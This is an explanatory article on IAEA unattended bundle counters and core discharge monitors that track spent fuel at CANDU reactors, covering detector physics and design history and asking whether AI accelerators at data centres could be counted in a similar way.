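# Unattended radiation counters for nuclear fuel, and whether AI accelerators could be counted the same way

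## Why do CANDU reactors need their spent fuel counted by machine?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material is used peacefully, installs unattended radiation counters in nuclear plants to count fuel as it moves, with no inspector present. These detectors are best known for their use at CANDU reactors, a Canadian heavy-water design that operators refuel while it runs. Spent fuel leaves such a reactor on most days. It is too radioactive to stand next to, and it contains plutonium, which can be used in weapons. An international agreement on AI might call for similar counters at data center doors to count accelerators, the specialised chips (such as GPUs) that train and run AI models. Whether the method would work for chips depends on why it works for fuel.

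### Refuelling a running reactor

Most power reactors hold all their fuel in one large pressure vessel. A CANDU core consists of hundreds of separate pressure tubes, called fuel channels, each of which nuclearfaq.ca likens to a miniature pressure vessel. Machines can open one channel and replace its fuel while the rest keep producing power, which is called on-load refuelling. The CANDU 6, the model at Point Lepreau in New Brunswick, has 380 channels with 12 fuel bundles in each, or 4,560 bundles in all, according to lecture slides at nuceng.ca (2003). A bundle is a short fuel assembly that the reactor takes in and discharges as one item. *Canada's used nuclear fuel* (2024), a backgrounder from the country's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), compares a bundle's size to that of a fireplace log. Each bundle is half a metre long and a tenth of a metre across, and weighs 24 kg, including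 about 20 kg of uranium.

*CANDU Fuel Management* (Rouben, 2003) explains that refuelling at power is the main way to keep the chain reaction going after the reactor's initial period of operation. A station that falls behind on refuelling eventually has to lower its power, so the fuel has to keep moving even when no inspector is there to watch.

Rouben describes how two fuelling machines latch onto opposite ends of a channel, one inserting fresh bundles and the other receiving an equal number of spent ones. The bundles move in steps called pushes, usually two at a time. In the scheme Rouben describes, one visit replaces eight of the channel's twelve bundles. The eight nearest the outlet end come out, and the other four slide along to the outlet end, where they stay until the next visit. Neighbouring channels are fuelled in opposite directions. The receiving machine then unlatches and carries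 the spent fuel to a discharge port, from which the bundles go into the spent fuel bay, a water pool that shields and cools them. According to NB Power's *Candu 6 Fuel*, bundles at Point Lepreau stay under water for about seven years before the operator moves them to dry concrete canisters.

Rouben puts the average at about two channels refuelled per day of full-power operation, which is 16 bundles a day or 112 a week. Some stations refuel on only two or three days of the week. The reactor's heat output gives a rough check on the average. A CANDU 6 produces about 2,060 megawatts of heat, and each kilogram of uranium yields 170 to 180 megawatt-hours before discharge, so the reactor discharges about 280 kg of uranium a day. That is 14 to 15 bundles a day, or about 100 a week.

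Reactors do not run at full power all year. *Nuclear Fuel Waste Projections in Canada* (Reilly, 2023), written for the waste organization, reports that Canada's stock of used bundles grew by about 76,691 between two annual counts. *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (Kanasewich) describes a fleet of 19 reactors, so the increase averages about 78 bundles per reactor per week. That average includes reactors of different sizes, and outages lower it.

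### What the inspectors have to detect

Safeguards are the technical measures by which the IAEA verifies that states keep their commitments about nuclear material. Canada concluded its safeguards agreement with the agency in February 1972, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Safeguards exist to detect diversion. For agreements of Canada's kind, the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, the agency does not have to prove where a missing bundle went. *IAEA Safeguards* (Hadfield, Cameron and Corcoran, 2000), written by safeguards officers at Point Lepreau and at Canada's nuclear regulator, describes safeguards as an early warning system. They do not physically stop anyone from taking fuel.

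To give early warning, inspectors must be able to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material before a state could turn it into a weapon. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. For plutonium it is 8 kg, a figure that allows for processing losses and is not a critical mass. The deadline for detecting diverted plutonium in irradiated fuel is three months from the diversion. This is based on an estimate that a state would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into metal weapon components, on the pessimistic assumption that it has already built and tested every facility it needs and has the rest of the device ready.

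Reactor fuel suits item accountancy, which means keeping and checking records of discrete, identifiable items. A plant that handles powders or solutions has to weigh and sample them instead, which introduces measurement error. The operator records each movement of fuel, and the IAEA checks this operator declaration. One way to check it is nondestructive assay, which measures nuclear material by its radiation or heat without taking a sample. An inspector can do this with a portable instrument. If an installed instrument does it and records the result while no inspector is present, the IAEA calls it unattended monitoring. Its purpose is continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence about an item since someone last verified it.

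At a light-water reactor, the IAEA can get most of this from a seal and an inspection during refuelling. The operator must shut the reactor down to open the core, and most safeguarded reactors run for 12 to 18 months between refuellings. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* (2014) describes the routine. The core usually stays sealed while the reactor is operating. When the operator opens it to refuel, inspectors may look down through the water to count the assemblies, read their identification numbers where they can, and check for the blue Cerenkov glow that irradiated fuel gives off in water. Then they reseal the core. *Operational Transparency* (Whitlock and Trask, 2011) points out that opening the core at any other time would require an extra shutdown, which outside observers would notice.

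A CANDU core never lies open like this. Its fuel sits end to end inside closed channels and passes from there straight into a fuelling machine, and nobody can physically inspect it until it reaches the spent fuel bay, as Whitlock (2024), in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, notes. Hadfield and colleagues say that the design simply does not allow inspectors to verify the core's inventory. At Point Lepreau they had to work it out by subtraction:

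bundles in the core now = bundles in the core at the start + fresh bundles loaded − spent bundles discharged

The result is only as reliable as the two flows on the right-hand side. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the integrity of the operator's records and of the counters at the bay.

Each visit to a channel swaps bundles one for one, so the total in the core stays at 4,560 whatever the operator does. Suppose an operator loads undeclared natural uranium, lets it absorb neutrons until it contains plutonium, and then removes it by an unwatched route. The subtraction still gives 4,560, and the declared books still balance. Hadfield and colleagues list this sort of undeclared production among the scenarios for Point Lepreau, along with the simpler one in which a declared spent bundle goes missing before it reaches the pool. To catch both, the IAEA needs its own record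 of every irradiated bundle that leaves the core, declared or not, because an audit of the operator's books cannot provide one.

### How many bundles make a significant quantity?

How much fuel a diverter would need depends on how much plutonium each bundle contains. *Nuclear Fuel Waste Projections in Canada* (Reilly, 2024) puts the stock of used bundles in June 2024 at about 3.3 million, containing 64,260 tonnes of heavy metal, or roughly 19.5 kg per bundle. The plutonium isotopes that fission readily make up nominally 0.27% of spent CANDU fuel, or about 53 grams per bundle. The significant quantity includes practically all plutonium, whatever its isotopes, so the rest (mostly plutonium-240) also counts and brings the total to roughly 70 grams per bundle.

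8,000 g ÷ 70 g per bundle ≈ 114 bundles

The 70 grams is an average. Under the eight-bundle scheme, half of the bundles removed have spent one refuelling interval in the reactor and half have spent two, so some hold more plutonium than others.

A CANDU 6 discharges a significant quantity of plutonium in about one week at the full-power rate of 112 bundles a week, or in a week and a half at the Canadian fleet's actual average of 78. Counting only the 53 grams of readily fissioning isotopes in each bundle raises a significant quantity to about 150 bundles, which is still no more than two weeks' discharge.

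Before the IAEA's three-month deadline passes, one reactor sends between nine and thirteen significant quantities to its pool. Inspectors who visited once a quarter and relied only on the operator's paperwork would have to trust the operator's count for all of it.

How hard missing fuel is to spot depends on how someone took it. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity is taken in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it is taken in small amounts over the accounting period. Abrupt diversion from a CANDU reactor would mean taking 114 bundles at once, which weigh about 2.7 tonnes and correspond to more than fourteen complete channel visits. In protracted diversion, someone could get a significant quantity in a year by taking one bundle in every fifty, since the reactor discharges about 5,800 bundles a year at full power. At the fleet's average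 rate, they would need to take roughly one in thirty-five. If a counter missed 2% of the bundles at full power, someone who knew which ones it missed could therefore take enough plutonium for a bomb each year without the counter detecting it.

Small bundles are easier to conceal than large ones, but a diverter needs more of them to get a useful quantity. The IAEA design guide makes this point about small modular reactors with short fuel elements, which it likens to CANDU fuel.

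The agency is much less concerned about fresh fuel. The significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, or over 500 fresh bundles, and the deadline for detecting a diversion is twelve months.

### The doubt that CANDU could be safeguarded

People had reason to doubt that a reactor refuelled at power could be safeguarded at all, but there is little evidence that they said so openly. That evidence comes from a Canadian nuclear heritage collection's catalogue entry for a presentation piece from about 1985, *Model of Safeguards bundle counter and seal*. According to the entry, the IAEA came under pressure in the early 1980s to show that nobody was diverting used fuel, and "American interests" tried to claim that an on-power fuelled reactor could not be safeguarded. The entry names no person, company or agency. Commercial rivalry between reactor vendors would be an obvious motive, but the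 entry does not mention it.

According to the same account, Canada's regulator then obtained funding and hired Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which designed the CANDU, to do the technical work. Andrew Stirling directed the programme and Victor Allen designed the bundle counter. The programme also produced cameras to photograph the refuelling, and sealed cages that would show whether anyone had removed stored fuel.

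The catalogue's chronology needs some correction. Canada and the IAEA had begun to study procedures and equipment for on-load reactors by 1970, according to *Canadian safeguards*, a 1992 conference paper from the utility Ontario Hydro. Canada expanded its help into a formal Canadian Safeguards Support Program in 1977 and had spent more than C$35 million on it by 1992. So the American objection, whoever raised it, may have added urgency or money, but Canada and the IAEA had already been studying the technical problem for a decade.

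*Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program*, by Stirling, Allen and Shorey, says that CANDU reactors had required a number of new unattended instruments, and that the design of the fuel-handling equipment strongly influences how much a safeguards system costs and how well it works. Because of this influence, core discharge monitors and bundle counters became part of the standard CANDU design. Whitlock dates this work from the late 1970s and cites it as an early example of building safeguards into a facility instead of adding them afterwards.

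Whitlock and Trask report that the IAEA considers CANDU reactors sufficiently safeguarded. They were AECL employees when they wrote this, so the IAEA's judgment comes second-hand from an interested party. However, the IAEA's own design guide recommends the same two instruments for maintaining continuity of knowledge on the core of an on-load reactor. Whitlock and Trask also concede that CANDU reactors cost the agency more to safeguard than other designs do, because it has to verify fuel movements daily and transfers to dry storage more often.

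### Along the fuel route

The IAEA's measures at Point Lepreau form what Hadfield and colleagues call "a tight boundary around the irradiated fuel flow path". They are meant to count fuel on the route it should take and to watch every other opening through which it could leave. Details vary between stations, but a bundle moves roughly as follows.

1. In the fresh fuel store, inspectors count boxes and bundles themselves once a year and measure a selection of them.
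2. At the fresh fuel port, where new bundles enter a fuelling machine, a yes/no monitor shows only whether irradiated fuel has passed, which it never should at that point.
3. Near the two faces of the reactor, core discharge monitors register fuel as it leaves the core, using neutron and gamma-ray detectors (though Point Lepreau was still waiting for its own in 2000).
4. At the ancillary ports, which lie off the normal fuel route, further yes/no monitors watch for irradiated fuel taking a side exit.
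5. At the entrance to the spent fuel bay, the bundle counter records how many bundles pass its gamma-ray detectors and in which direction.
6. At the reactor building's doors and airlocks, cameras cover the possibility that someone brings fuel out by a way meant for people and equipment.
7. In the bay itself, cameras watch the pool, and seals close the frames in which the bundles lie stacked, so that inspectors need not keep recounting them.

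The instruments at stops 3 and 5 should register the same fuel, first as it leaves the core and again as it arrives at the pool. Their records are meant to be compared, and a bundle that appears in only one needs to be explained.

Spent fuel moves from the bay to dry storage, and for a long time people watched these transfers in person. At Point Lepreau in 2000, the station's cameras and seals did not cover the mile or so of road to the concrete canisters. IAEA inspectors therefore counted the bundles out of the pool, accompanied them along the road and watched the loading, which kept them at the station for most of the summer. The agency has since moved to an equipment-based approach for such transfers across Canada's reactors. Kanasewich, who directs the Canadian regulator's international safeguards division, reports that the approach varies from site to site, even with a single reactor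 type.

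## How does a counter tell how many bundles passed and in which direction?

At a CANDU 6, spent fuel leaves the fuelling machine through a port in the wall of the discharge room. The machine first lowers its heavy water below the level of the port. A ram then pushes the bundles through the air, two at a time, onto the ladle of an elevator that carries them down towards the pool. *Photon And Neutron Spectra From Spent Fuel Bundles For CANDU 6 Reactors* (Aydogdu and Tsang, 2007) describes this sequence and notes that each port has its own bundle counter close by. Each counter therefore has to determine the number of bundles and their direction as they pass through a single port, end first and in pairs.

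### The gamma-ray signal

A bundle fresh from the core is full of short-lived fission products that emit gamma rays. Aydogdu and Tsang at AECL calculated that 15 minutes after discharge, the dose rate almost in contact with an average bundle is about 96,000 sieverts per hour, or 27 per second; a dose of five sieverts is usually fatal. Their table of gamma energies adds up to nearly 10¹⁷ gamma rays per second. About 8% of these carry more than 1 MeV, enough to pass through centimetres of steel.

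Unirradiated fuel emits only the weak, low-energy radiation of natural uranium, so a detector set to respond to spent fuel does not register it. A strong signal is good evidence that the passing object has been in a reactor. It does not measure plutonium, because nearly all the gamma rays come from fission products.

Spent fuel also emits neutrons, but only about 300,000 per second from the same bundle. Aydogdu and Tsang put the gamma dose rate at some 300 million times the neutron dose rate. They suggest that a counter could detect the neutrons instead, though it would need a material such as polyethylene to slow them down and a way to suppress the gamma rays. Its advantage would be that the neutron dose rate falls only by a factor of about four over six years of cooling, while the gamma dose rate falls by a factor of 3,000, to 32 sieverts per hour.

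This drop in signal matters if fuel comes back out of the pool through the port, because the counter should register a returning bundle whether it is an hour old or several years old. If the counter's threshold were one-thousandth of the signal from newly discharged fuel, a six-year-old bundle would pass without triggering it, although anyone standing next to that bundle would still receive a fatal dose in about ten minutes.

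Brightness is also a poor guide to the number of bundles. For the first few months after discharge, a bundle's gamma output depends on the power it was running at. Aydogdu and Tsang's high-power bundle is 1.37 times as bright as their average one, and bundles near the ends of a channel run at lower power than those in the middle. Two dim bundles could therefore look much like one bright one. Length is a better basis for counting because it is the same for all bundles.

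### Collimation

Measuring length requires knowing where the fuel is, but gamma rays spread out in all directions. If an unshielded detector is 30 cm from the fuel's path, a bundle one metre further along the path still produces about 8% of the signal of a bundle directly opposite. This estimate uses the inverse-square law and treats the bundle as a point. The reading therefore climbs gradually as fuel approaches, with no clear moment of arrival. New fuel a metre away would also produce about 250 times the signal of a six-year-old bundle directly in front of the detector.

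A collimator solves this. It is a block of dense material, usually lead, with a narrow slit through which the detector views a short stretch of the path. Ignoring the width of the detector itself, the length of path in view is

length in view = slit width × distance from detector to fuel path ÷ distance from detector to slit opening

With a slit 1 cm wide whose opening is 10 cm in front of the detector, a detector 30 cm from the path views 3 cm of it. The reading jumps when the leading end of a bundle enters that stretch and drops when the trailing end leaves it. Some energetic gamma rays get through the lead, so the jump and drop are never perfectly sharp, but they are sharp enough to treat each detector as an on/off switch.

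### Reading direction and number from several detectors

A single switch of this kind cannot show which way a bundle is moving, because the bundle produces the same on-and-off signal in either direction. It also cannot reliably show how many bundles passed, because a pair takes as long to pass as a single bundle moving at half the speed.

A counter can use a row of detectors along the path to tell how many bundles passed and in which direction. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), this works even when two bundles move together, as they normally do, if the collimated detectors are placed correctly and the algorithm suits the facility. The handbook does not give the algorithm, so the following example illustrates one arrangement that would work, though real counters may use different logic.

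Four detectors, A to D, stand 30 cm apart along the path, with A nearest the reactor and D nearest the bay. A bundle is 50 cm long, so it can cover two neighbouring detectors but never three. A pair is 100 cm long and can cover all four, which span 90 cm. In the table, a pair goes to the bay and then a single bundle comes back.

| Event (illustrative) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fuel in view | off | off | off | off |
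| Pair's leading end reaches A | **on** | off | off | off |
| Leading end reaches B | **on** | **on** | off | off |
| Leading end reaches C | **on** | **on** | **on** | off |
| Leading end reaches D | **on** | **on** | **on** | **on** |
| Pair's trailing end leaves A | off | **on** | **on** | **on** |
| Trailing end leaves B | off | off | **on** | **on** |
| Trailing end leaves C | off | off | off | **on** |
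| Trailing end leaves D: two bundles to the bay | off | off | off | off |
| Single bundle's leading end reaches D | off | off | off | **on** |
| Leading end reaches C | off | off | **on** | **on** |
| Trailing end leaves D | off | off | **on** | off |
| Leading end reaches B | off | **on** | **on** | off |
| Trailing end leaves C | off | **on** | off | off |
| Leading end reaches A | **on** | **on** | off | off |
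| Trailing end leaves B | **on** | off | off | off |
| Trailing end leaves A: one bundle back from the bay | off | off | off | off |

The counter determines direction from the order in which the detectors switch on and off. Fuel bound for the bay switches A on first and D off last, while returning fuel switches D on first and A off last. The counter determines the number of bundles from how many detectors are on at once, which is four for a pair and at most two for a single bundle. The ram can push slowly, or stop halfway and start again, without changing either result. If it pushes fuel as far as B and then pulls it back, A is both the first detector on and the last one off, and the counter records no crossing.

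This layout can also tell a pair of bundles from a single bundle if any one detector fails, because a pair still switches on all three remaining detectors at the same time, while a single bundle never switches on more than two at a time.

The electronics must take readings often enough to catch each combination of detectors that are on. All four are on together for only 10 cm of travel. If the ram moves at 10 cm per second, that lasts one second, and a recorder that takes a reading every five seconds could miss it and mistake a pair for something else. *Continuous Remote Unattended Monitoring for Safeguards Data Collection Systems* (Klosterbuer, Halbig and colleagues, 1994) lists unattended systems supported by Los Alamos National Laboratory with measuring intervals from one second to one minute. A minute is fine for plutonium that stays still during an assay, but far too long for determining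 the order in which a moving bundle's edges pass the detectors.

### From Sandia's prototype to Bruce B

Sandia Laboratories in the United States built a bundle counter before the Canadian programme did. *An Irradiated Fuel Bundle Counter* (Campbell and Todd, 1975) described the prototype, which counted irradiated fuel leaving a reactor refuelled at power and had already been in operation by then. The paper's abstract lists topics that designers of these instruments still work on, including radiation detection, data processing, unattended operation and data security, but gives no results. *Surveillance and Containment Instrumentation International Safeguards* (Ney and Campbell, 1977) presented the counter, alongside a secure surveillance camera, as one of Sandia's unattended instruments.

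The Canadian counter was for the 600 MW CANDU, now called the CANDU 6. *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter* (Allen and Stirling, 1979) describes a prototype with four Geiger counters. A microprocessor decoded their signals and printed a log of bundle movements for the IAEA. A Geiger counter is a gas-filled tube that produces a pulse when radiation ionises the gas. It does not measure the energy of the radiation, and very intense fields overwhelm it, but neither weakness matters much here because the device only has to detect whether fuel is in front of it. On/off signals were also easier for the limited microprocessors of 1979 to process.

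Allen and Stirling tested the prototype on a fuel transfer simulator. With a simulator, the experimenter knows exactly how many bundles went past and in which direction, and so can identify every missed or false count. At a working reactor, the counts can only be compared with the operator's records or with another instrument. However, a simulator cannot reproduce years of radiation damage to cables and detectors. The paper covers the test results and the expected detection limits, but its abstract gives no figures for either.

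Before installing an unattended system, the IAEA still runs it on simulated signals at its headquarters for at least 90 days, roughly the interval between inspectors' visits. The system goes to a plant only if it runs the whole period without a failure. This catches bad components and configuration errors while technicians can easily reach them.

The design of the 600 MW stations provided for counters, but that of Bruce B, a 3,000 MW station with several reactors, did not. *Installation of an Irradiated Fuel Bundle Discharge Counter at Bruce NGS-B* (Ironside and Gordon, 1985) describes the IAEA's first retrofit of such equipment at a multi-unit CANDU station approaching its first chain reaction. The IAEA was responsible for the whole project, which also involved AECL, contractors, manufacturers, the utility and the Canadian regulator. They had to fit the work around the station's start-up.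 Starting before the reactor ran helped because no spent fuel had yet passed through the discharge areas.

Ironside worked for the utility, Ontario Hydro, and Gordon for the firm MONSERCO. Their abstract reports that the installation succeeded and that the IAEA had demonstrated the counter's capability and performance. It gives no error rate, so the retrofit is better evidence that the IAEA could install a counter in an unprepared plant than of the counter's accuracy.

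### The VIFM

By the early 1990s the IAEA had too many kinds of equipment, so in 1992 it set up a programme to standardise its instruments. The programme's advisers recommended VXI, an international standard for plugging measurement modules into a shared chassis, as the first choice for unattended monitoring. Canadian work on a VXI monitor began in late 1992, according to *Performance Results from the First Integrated NDA VXI Safeguards System* (Bot and Messner, 1997).

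The immediate motive for developing the VXI Irradiated Fuel Monitor (VIFM) was a system of core discharge monitors at one large CANDU station. That system worked well, but it had 64 detectors spread over a kilometre, three main computers and 17 other pieces of computerised equipment. Its custom software was expensive, and engineers could not easily adapt it to other plants. The Canadian Safeguards Support Program wanted a monitor that could serve one to 96 detectors without new hardware or software design. The IAEA now uses VIFM to stand for VXI Integrated Fuel Monitor.

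In a VIFM, a data acquisition module reads the detectors and passes the readings to a computer in a sealed cabinet. Keeffe, Ellacott and Truong report in *Development of Multimedia Computer-Based Training for VXI Irradiated Fuel Monitors* that the software uses LabVIEW, a graphical programming language for measurement systems. Bundle counters and core discharge monitors can share this equipment, and an inspector sees both through one interface. A backup power supply keeps the system recording through short outages. The IAEA lists silicon diodes and fission chambers as the detectors for the VIFM family as a whole. Fission chambers detect neutrons, so the gamma-ray detectors in the bundle counter are presumably silicon diodes.

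The first VIFMs were installed in several nuclear plants in early 1997. All used the same components, and they ranged from simple bundle counters to a cabinet that combined five measurement systems. Bot and Messner report a wide dynamic range, which helps with fuel whose radiation intensity varies by a factor of thousands. They also say the recorded signals have better fidelity and time resolution than those of any IAEA system then in use. They expected analysts to be able to use the signal's fine structure to learn details of the transfer that earlier instruments had obscured. These are the developers' own assessments, and their extended abstract does not report counting errors.

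A later paper by Bot and Messner describes additions to the family, including cadmium telluride detectors and detectors that authenticate their own signals. *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method* (2021), by IAEA staff members Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl, still describes the VIFM bundle counter as the traditional way to count bundles transferred to the pool.

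### How the fuel-handling equipment sets the cost and the quality

Stirling and colleagues point out that fuel-handling design affects the cost and effectiveness of safeguards, and the illustrative counter shows how. Its rule for counting bundles works only because the machinery restricts what can come through the port. The ram pushes two bundles onto the ladle, the elevator takes them away, and the detectors turn off before the next pair arrives. If two pairs came through with no gap between them, all four detectors would stay on for an extra metre of travel, and a counter that used only the number of detectors on at once would record two bundles instead of four.

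Detector spacing also depends on how the bundles are oriented. If they rolled through sideways instead of end first, each would cover only a tenth of a metre of the path. The detectors would have to stand about five times closer together, behind narrower slits, and take readings five times as often for fuel moving at the same speed. If bundles could arrive in any orientation or in a loose heap, no fixed spacing would work, and the instrument would have to identify individual bundles.

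Every port needs a counter, so the plant's layout determines how many the IAEA needs. The layout also determines much of the cost of connecting them, because the detectors sit in an intensely radioactive room, separated by walls and long cable runs from an electronics cabinet somewhere safer. Bot and Messner report that a new way to use ordinary reactor-control cable made it possible to install systems that had previously been too expensive or technically infeasible. The detectors themselves can be very cheap, as work on dry storage silos has shown.

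### Silos and storage pools elsewhere

After years in the pool, CANDU fuel goes into sealed canisters, and at some sites a shielded transfer device lowers these into concrete silos. Narrow verification tubes run down the length of each silo so that inspectors can lower a detector and measure the radiation profile of the stack. The IAEA also uses the tubes to monitor loading. Its silo entry gamma monitor has two silicon detectors at different heights in the tubes. A canister going down passes the upper detector first, so the order of the signals shows which way it is moving. Up to eight silos can share one electronics cabinet. Once a silo is full, inspectors replace the detectors with seals, and the operator welds the cover shut.

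*Low-Cost, Low-Power Sensors for Monitoring CANDU Reactor Waste in Dry Storage Silos* (Maxey, Hayes and Whitaker, 2005) describes an Oak Ridge National Laboratory system meant to stay in place. It uses three ionization chambers, which are gas-filled tubes that produce a current in proportion to the radiation. The laboratory made the chambers from copper tubing, wire, epoxy and argon, and powered them with lithium batteries designed to last ten years. The materials for each sensor and its amplifier cost much less than $100. Four sensors from one batch differed in response by at most 4%, and their calibration was essentially unchanged after 18 hours of heat and extreme humidity.

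For the field test, the team chose a silo that already contained one canister and recorded the loading of another. The sensors hung in a verification tube at these depths:

| Sensor | Depth | Peak reading as the canister passed |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.47 m | about 42 R/h |
| II | 1.97 m | about 50 R/h |
| III | 4.57 m | about 50 R/h |

R/h, roentgens per hour, is an older unit of radiation intensity. The three peaks came in order from top to bottom, as expected for a canister going in. Sensor I gave a lower reading than the others, probably because more concrete lay between it and the canister. Such differences would cause errors in a system that relied on peak height, but they do not affect the order of the peaks.

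Without a collimator, Sensor III read about 3 R/h before the transfer began, from the canister already below it, and about 10 R/h afterwards. A switch with a 5 R/h threshold would have stayed on permanently once the new canister was in place.

The test produced a false signal too. When a crane set the transfer device down on the silo, the jolt caused a voltage spike in all three sensors at once. A single canister moving down the silo cannot reach three separate depths at the same instant, so software that checks the order can discard the spike. (The sensitivity to movement was deliberate, as a guard against tampering.)

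Maxey and colleagues conclude that nobody could remove material from a monitored silo undetected. Their published field data cover one transfer, a canister going in over about three minutes. The data demonstrate direction sensing well, but the team did not test a removal, and one transfer is too few to estimate how often the system would miss a transfer.

The method also works underwater. At Thorp, a plant in England for reprocessing spent fuel, containers of fuel pass through a channel between the pool where casks are unloaded and the main storage pool. Klosterbuer and colleagues describe a pair of underwater ionization chambers in the channel that detect each container and its direction. Hosier, Insch and colleagues report in *Unattended System for Monitoring Storage Cask Movement at the Thorp Facility* that the detectors also trigger a video system, which stamps each image with the date,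 the time and whether the container was going into or out of the storage pool. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, used and evaluated the system. An earlier monitor at the surrounding Sellafield site also paired radiation detectors with video, according to *Unattended system for monitoring skip movement at the Sellafield Facility* (1989).

The system at Thorp counts containers. Each rack or open-topped skip holds several fuel assemblies or elements, and inspectors cannot tell how many from the signals of the two gamma detectors it passes. The camera records the container's identification, which inspectors can look up in the operator's records, but they need those records or another measurement to know the contents. CANDU counters avoid this problem because the port delivers bare bundles of a standard length.

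Counting at Fugen, a Japanese reactor, required more information about each item because both fresh and spent fuel moved between the core and the storage ponds. *FUGM Hardware Operation Manual* (Wenz, Menlove and colleagues) describes a monitor at each end of the transfer chute. The larger monitor combines neutron detectors with two ionization chambers, and its readings help identify the type of fuel passing. The smaller has only two ionization chambers and provides a second check on direction.

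## How is fuel detected as it leaves the reactor core?

The core discharge monitor counts fuel as it leaves the core, using detectors close to the reactor. Inspectors need this count to notice if a fuelling machine takes its load somewhere other than the spent fuel bay. The bundle counter at the bay records only what arrives there, so it would record nothing, just as on a day without refuelling.

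The trip from core to pool can be long. At Bruce A, an Ontario station where several reactors share one storage area, trolleys carry the fuelling machines through connecting tunnels. In one refuelling run there in 1987, spent fuel stayed in the machine for about five hours. *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* (Halbig and Monticone, 1990) describes that run and notes that such a station has many possible diversion routes. The IAEA could monitor the routes with cameras, seals and short-notice inspections, but that takes a lot of staff time. A radiation measurement also shows whether a moving machine contains irradiated fuel, which a camera image does not.

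The IAEA's reactor design guide lists core discharge monitors among the measures against the removal of fuel from the core and undeclared plutonium production. A diverter might hide the removal of fuel with dummies, false records or fuel borrowed from elsewhere. If the material was never declared, no one would notice its absence from the spent fuel bay, but a monitor at the core could still record its discharge if it left through a fuel channel.

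### Conditions beside the core

Fuel is harder to detect at the core than at the bay. All the fuel counted at the bay passes through one port at a known distance, so a lead slit can limit each detector's view to a few centimetres. At the core, fuel can come out of any of several hundred channels, spread over a face nearly seven metres across at Bruce A, so the detector has to accept radiation from the whole vault, the shielded space in front of the reactor face. This includes radiation from the reactor itself, the coolant pipes, contaminated steel and any spent fuel already in the fuelling machine.

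Distance affects the signal too. In the 1987 run, one of the refuelled channels was about 15 m from the detectors and another about 11 m. By the inverse-square law, identical fuel would produce a stronger signal from the nearer channel by a factor of

(15 ÷ 11)² ≈ 1.9

One pair of bundles could therefore look like two pairs farther away. Without a slit, the detectors also cannot locate the ends of a bundle to measure its length. The monitor has to count pushes instead. Inspectors can double that count to get the number of bundles only if the operator always pushes them in pairs, as Bruce A did.

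The equipment also has to be durable, because the vault is inaccessible while the reactor runs.

### Turning gamma rays into neutrons

Although spent fuel emits far more gamma rays than neutrons, Halbig and Monticone's main detectors count neutrons, which they produce from the gamma rays.

A gamma ray with enough energy can knock a neutron, called a photoneutron, out of certain light nuclei. Deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen in heavy water, has a nucleus of one proton and one neutron, which a gamma ray above about 2.2 MeV can split apart. Beryllium releases a neutron when it absorbs a gamma ray above about 1.67 MeV. Gamma rays below the threshold cannot free a neutron, even in large numbers, because their energies do not combine.

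This excludes much of the radiation that could cause confusion. Caesium-137, a common contaminant from old fuel, produces gamma rays of 0.66 MeV. Cobalt-60, which forms in steel exposed to neutrons, emits at 1.17 and 1.33 MeV. All three energies are below both thresholds. Fuel just out of the core contains many short-lived fission products that emit above them. One longer-lived example is lanthanum-140, some of whose gamma rays have an energy of 2.52 MeV. When one of these splits a deuterium nucleus, the energy left over is

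2.52 MeV − 2.22 MeV = 0.30 MeV

The neutron and proton share this about equally. With beryllium, about 0.85 MeV is left over, and the neutron gets most of it.

A fission chamber, a gas-filled tube with a thin coating of uranium, sits inside the beryllium or heavy water and counts the neutrons. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the two fragments fly apart with a combined energy of about 170 MeV, and the one that crosses the gas produces a large electrical pulse. A gamma ray deposits far less energy in the gas, so its pulse is smaller and the electronics can discard it. The material around the chamber also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission.

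Halbig and Monticone note that fission chambers are practically immune to high gamma dose rates. Other detectors would need electronics or very heavy shielding to separate the useful gamma rays from the much larger number of weaker ones.

Some gamma rays unrelated to refuelling still pass the threshold. While a reactor runs, fast neutrons turn some of the oxygen in its coolant into nitrogen-16, which emits gamma rays of about 6 MeV. The idea of detecting fuel discharges came from a study of whether high-energy gamma rays could be used to monitor reactor power. In that study, Bot Engineering, the firm of David Bot, who later worked on the VIFM, detected such gamma rays near a reactor's external coolant piping.

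### What ionization chambers add

The Bruce A package also included two ionization chambers, one bare and one shielded, which have no comparable energy threshold. Halbig and Monticone included them because an ionization chamber still responds to the radiation in the vault long after the reactor has shut down, whereas the high-energy gamma rays that trigger the main detectors fade quickly. It also helped that the electronics already had inputs for such chambers, and that the chambers would probably need very little maintenance and no adjustment in 20 years.

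Using both a bare and a shielded chamber also makes the system harder to fool. Shielding absorbs low-energy gamma rays more readily than high-energy ones, so the ratio of the two readings depends on the mix of energies. To imitate or mask a fuel discharge with another radiation source, someone would have to produce the right response in both chambers and the neutron detector at the same time.

### The trial at Bruce A

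Halbig of Los Alamos and Monticone of the IAEA tested this combination at Unit 3 of Bruce A in the summer of 1987. They tried a beryllium detector and a heavy-water detector. The beryllium detector was readily available and familiar, since the IAEA had used it for safeguards and Los Alamos had used it during the cleanup of the Three Mile Island reactor. Heavy water was easy to get at a CANDU station.

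The detectors were mounted on the same trolley as the fuelling machine. Their electronics package, GRAND (Gamma Ray And Neutron Detector), had to be within 10 m of them, so it was mounted there too, inside a 1,365 kg lead shield. Every 10 to 11 seconds, the GRAND took a reading from one neutron detector and one ionization chamber and sent it over the station's wiring to a laptop beside the refuelling console in the control room.

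The equipment on the trolley ran unattended for five weeks, but someone probably had to tend the laptop more often, because it collected about 750 kilobytes of data a day and each floppy disk held only 700.

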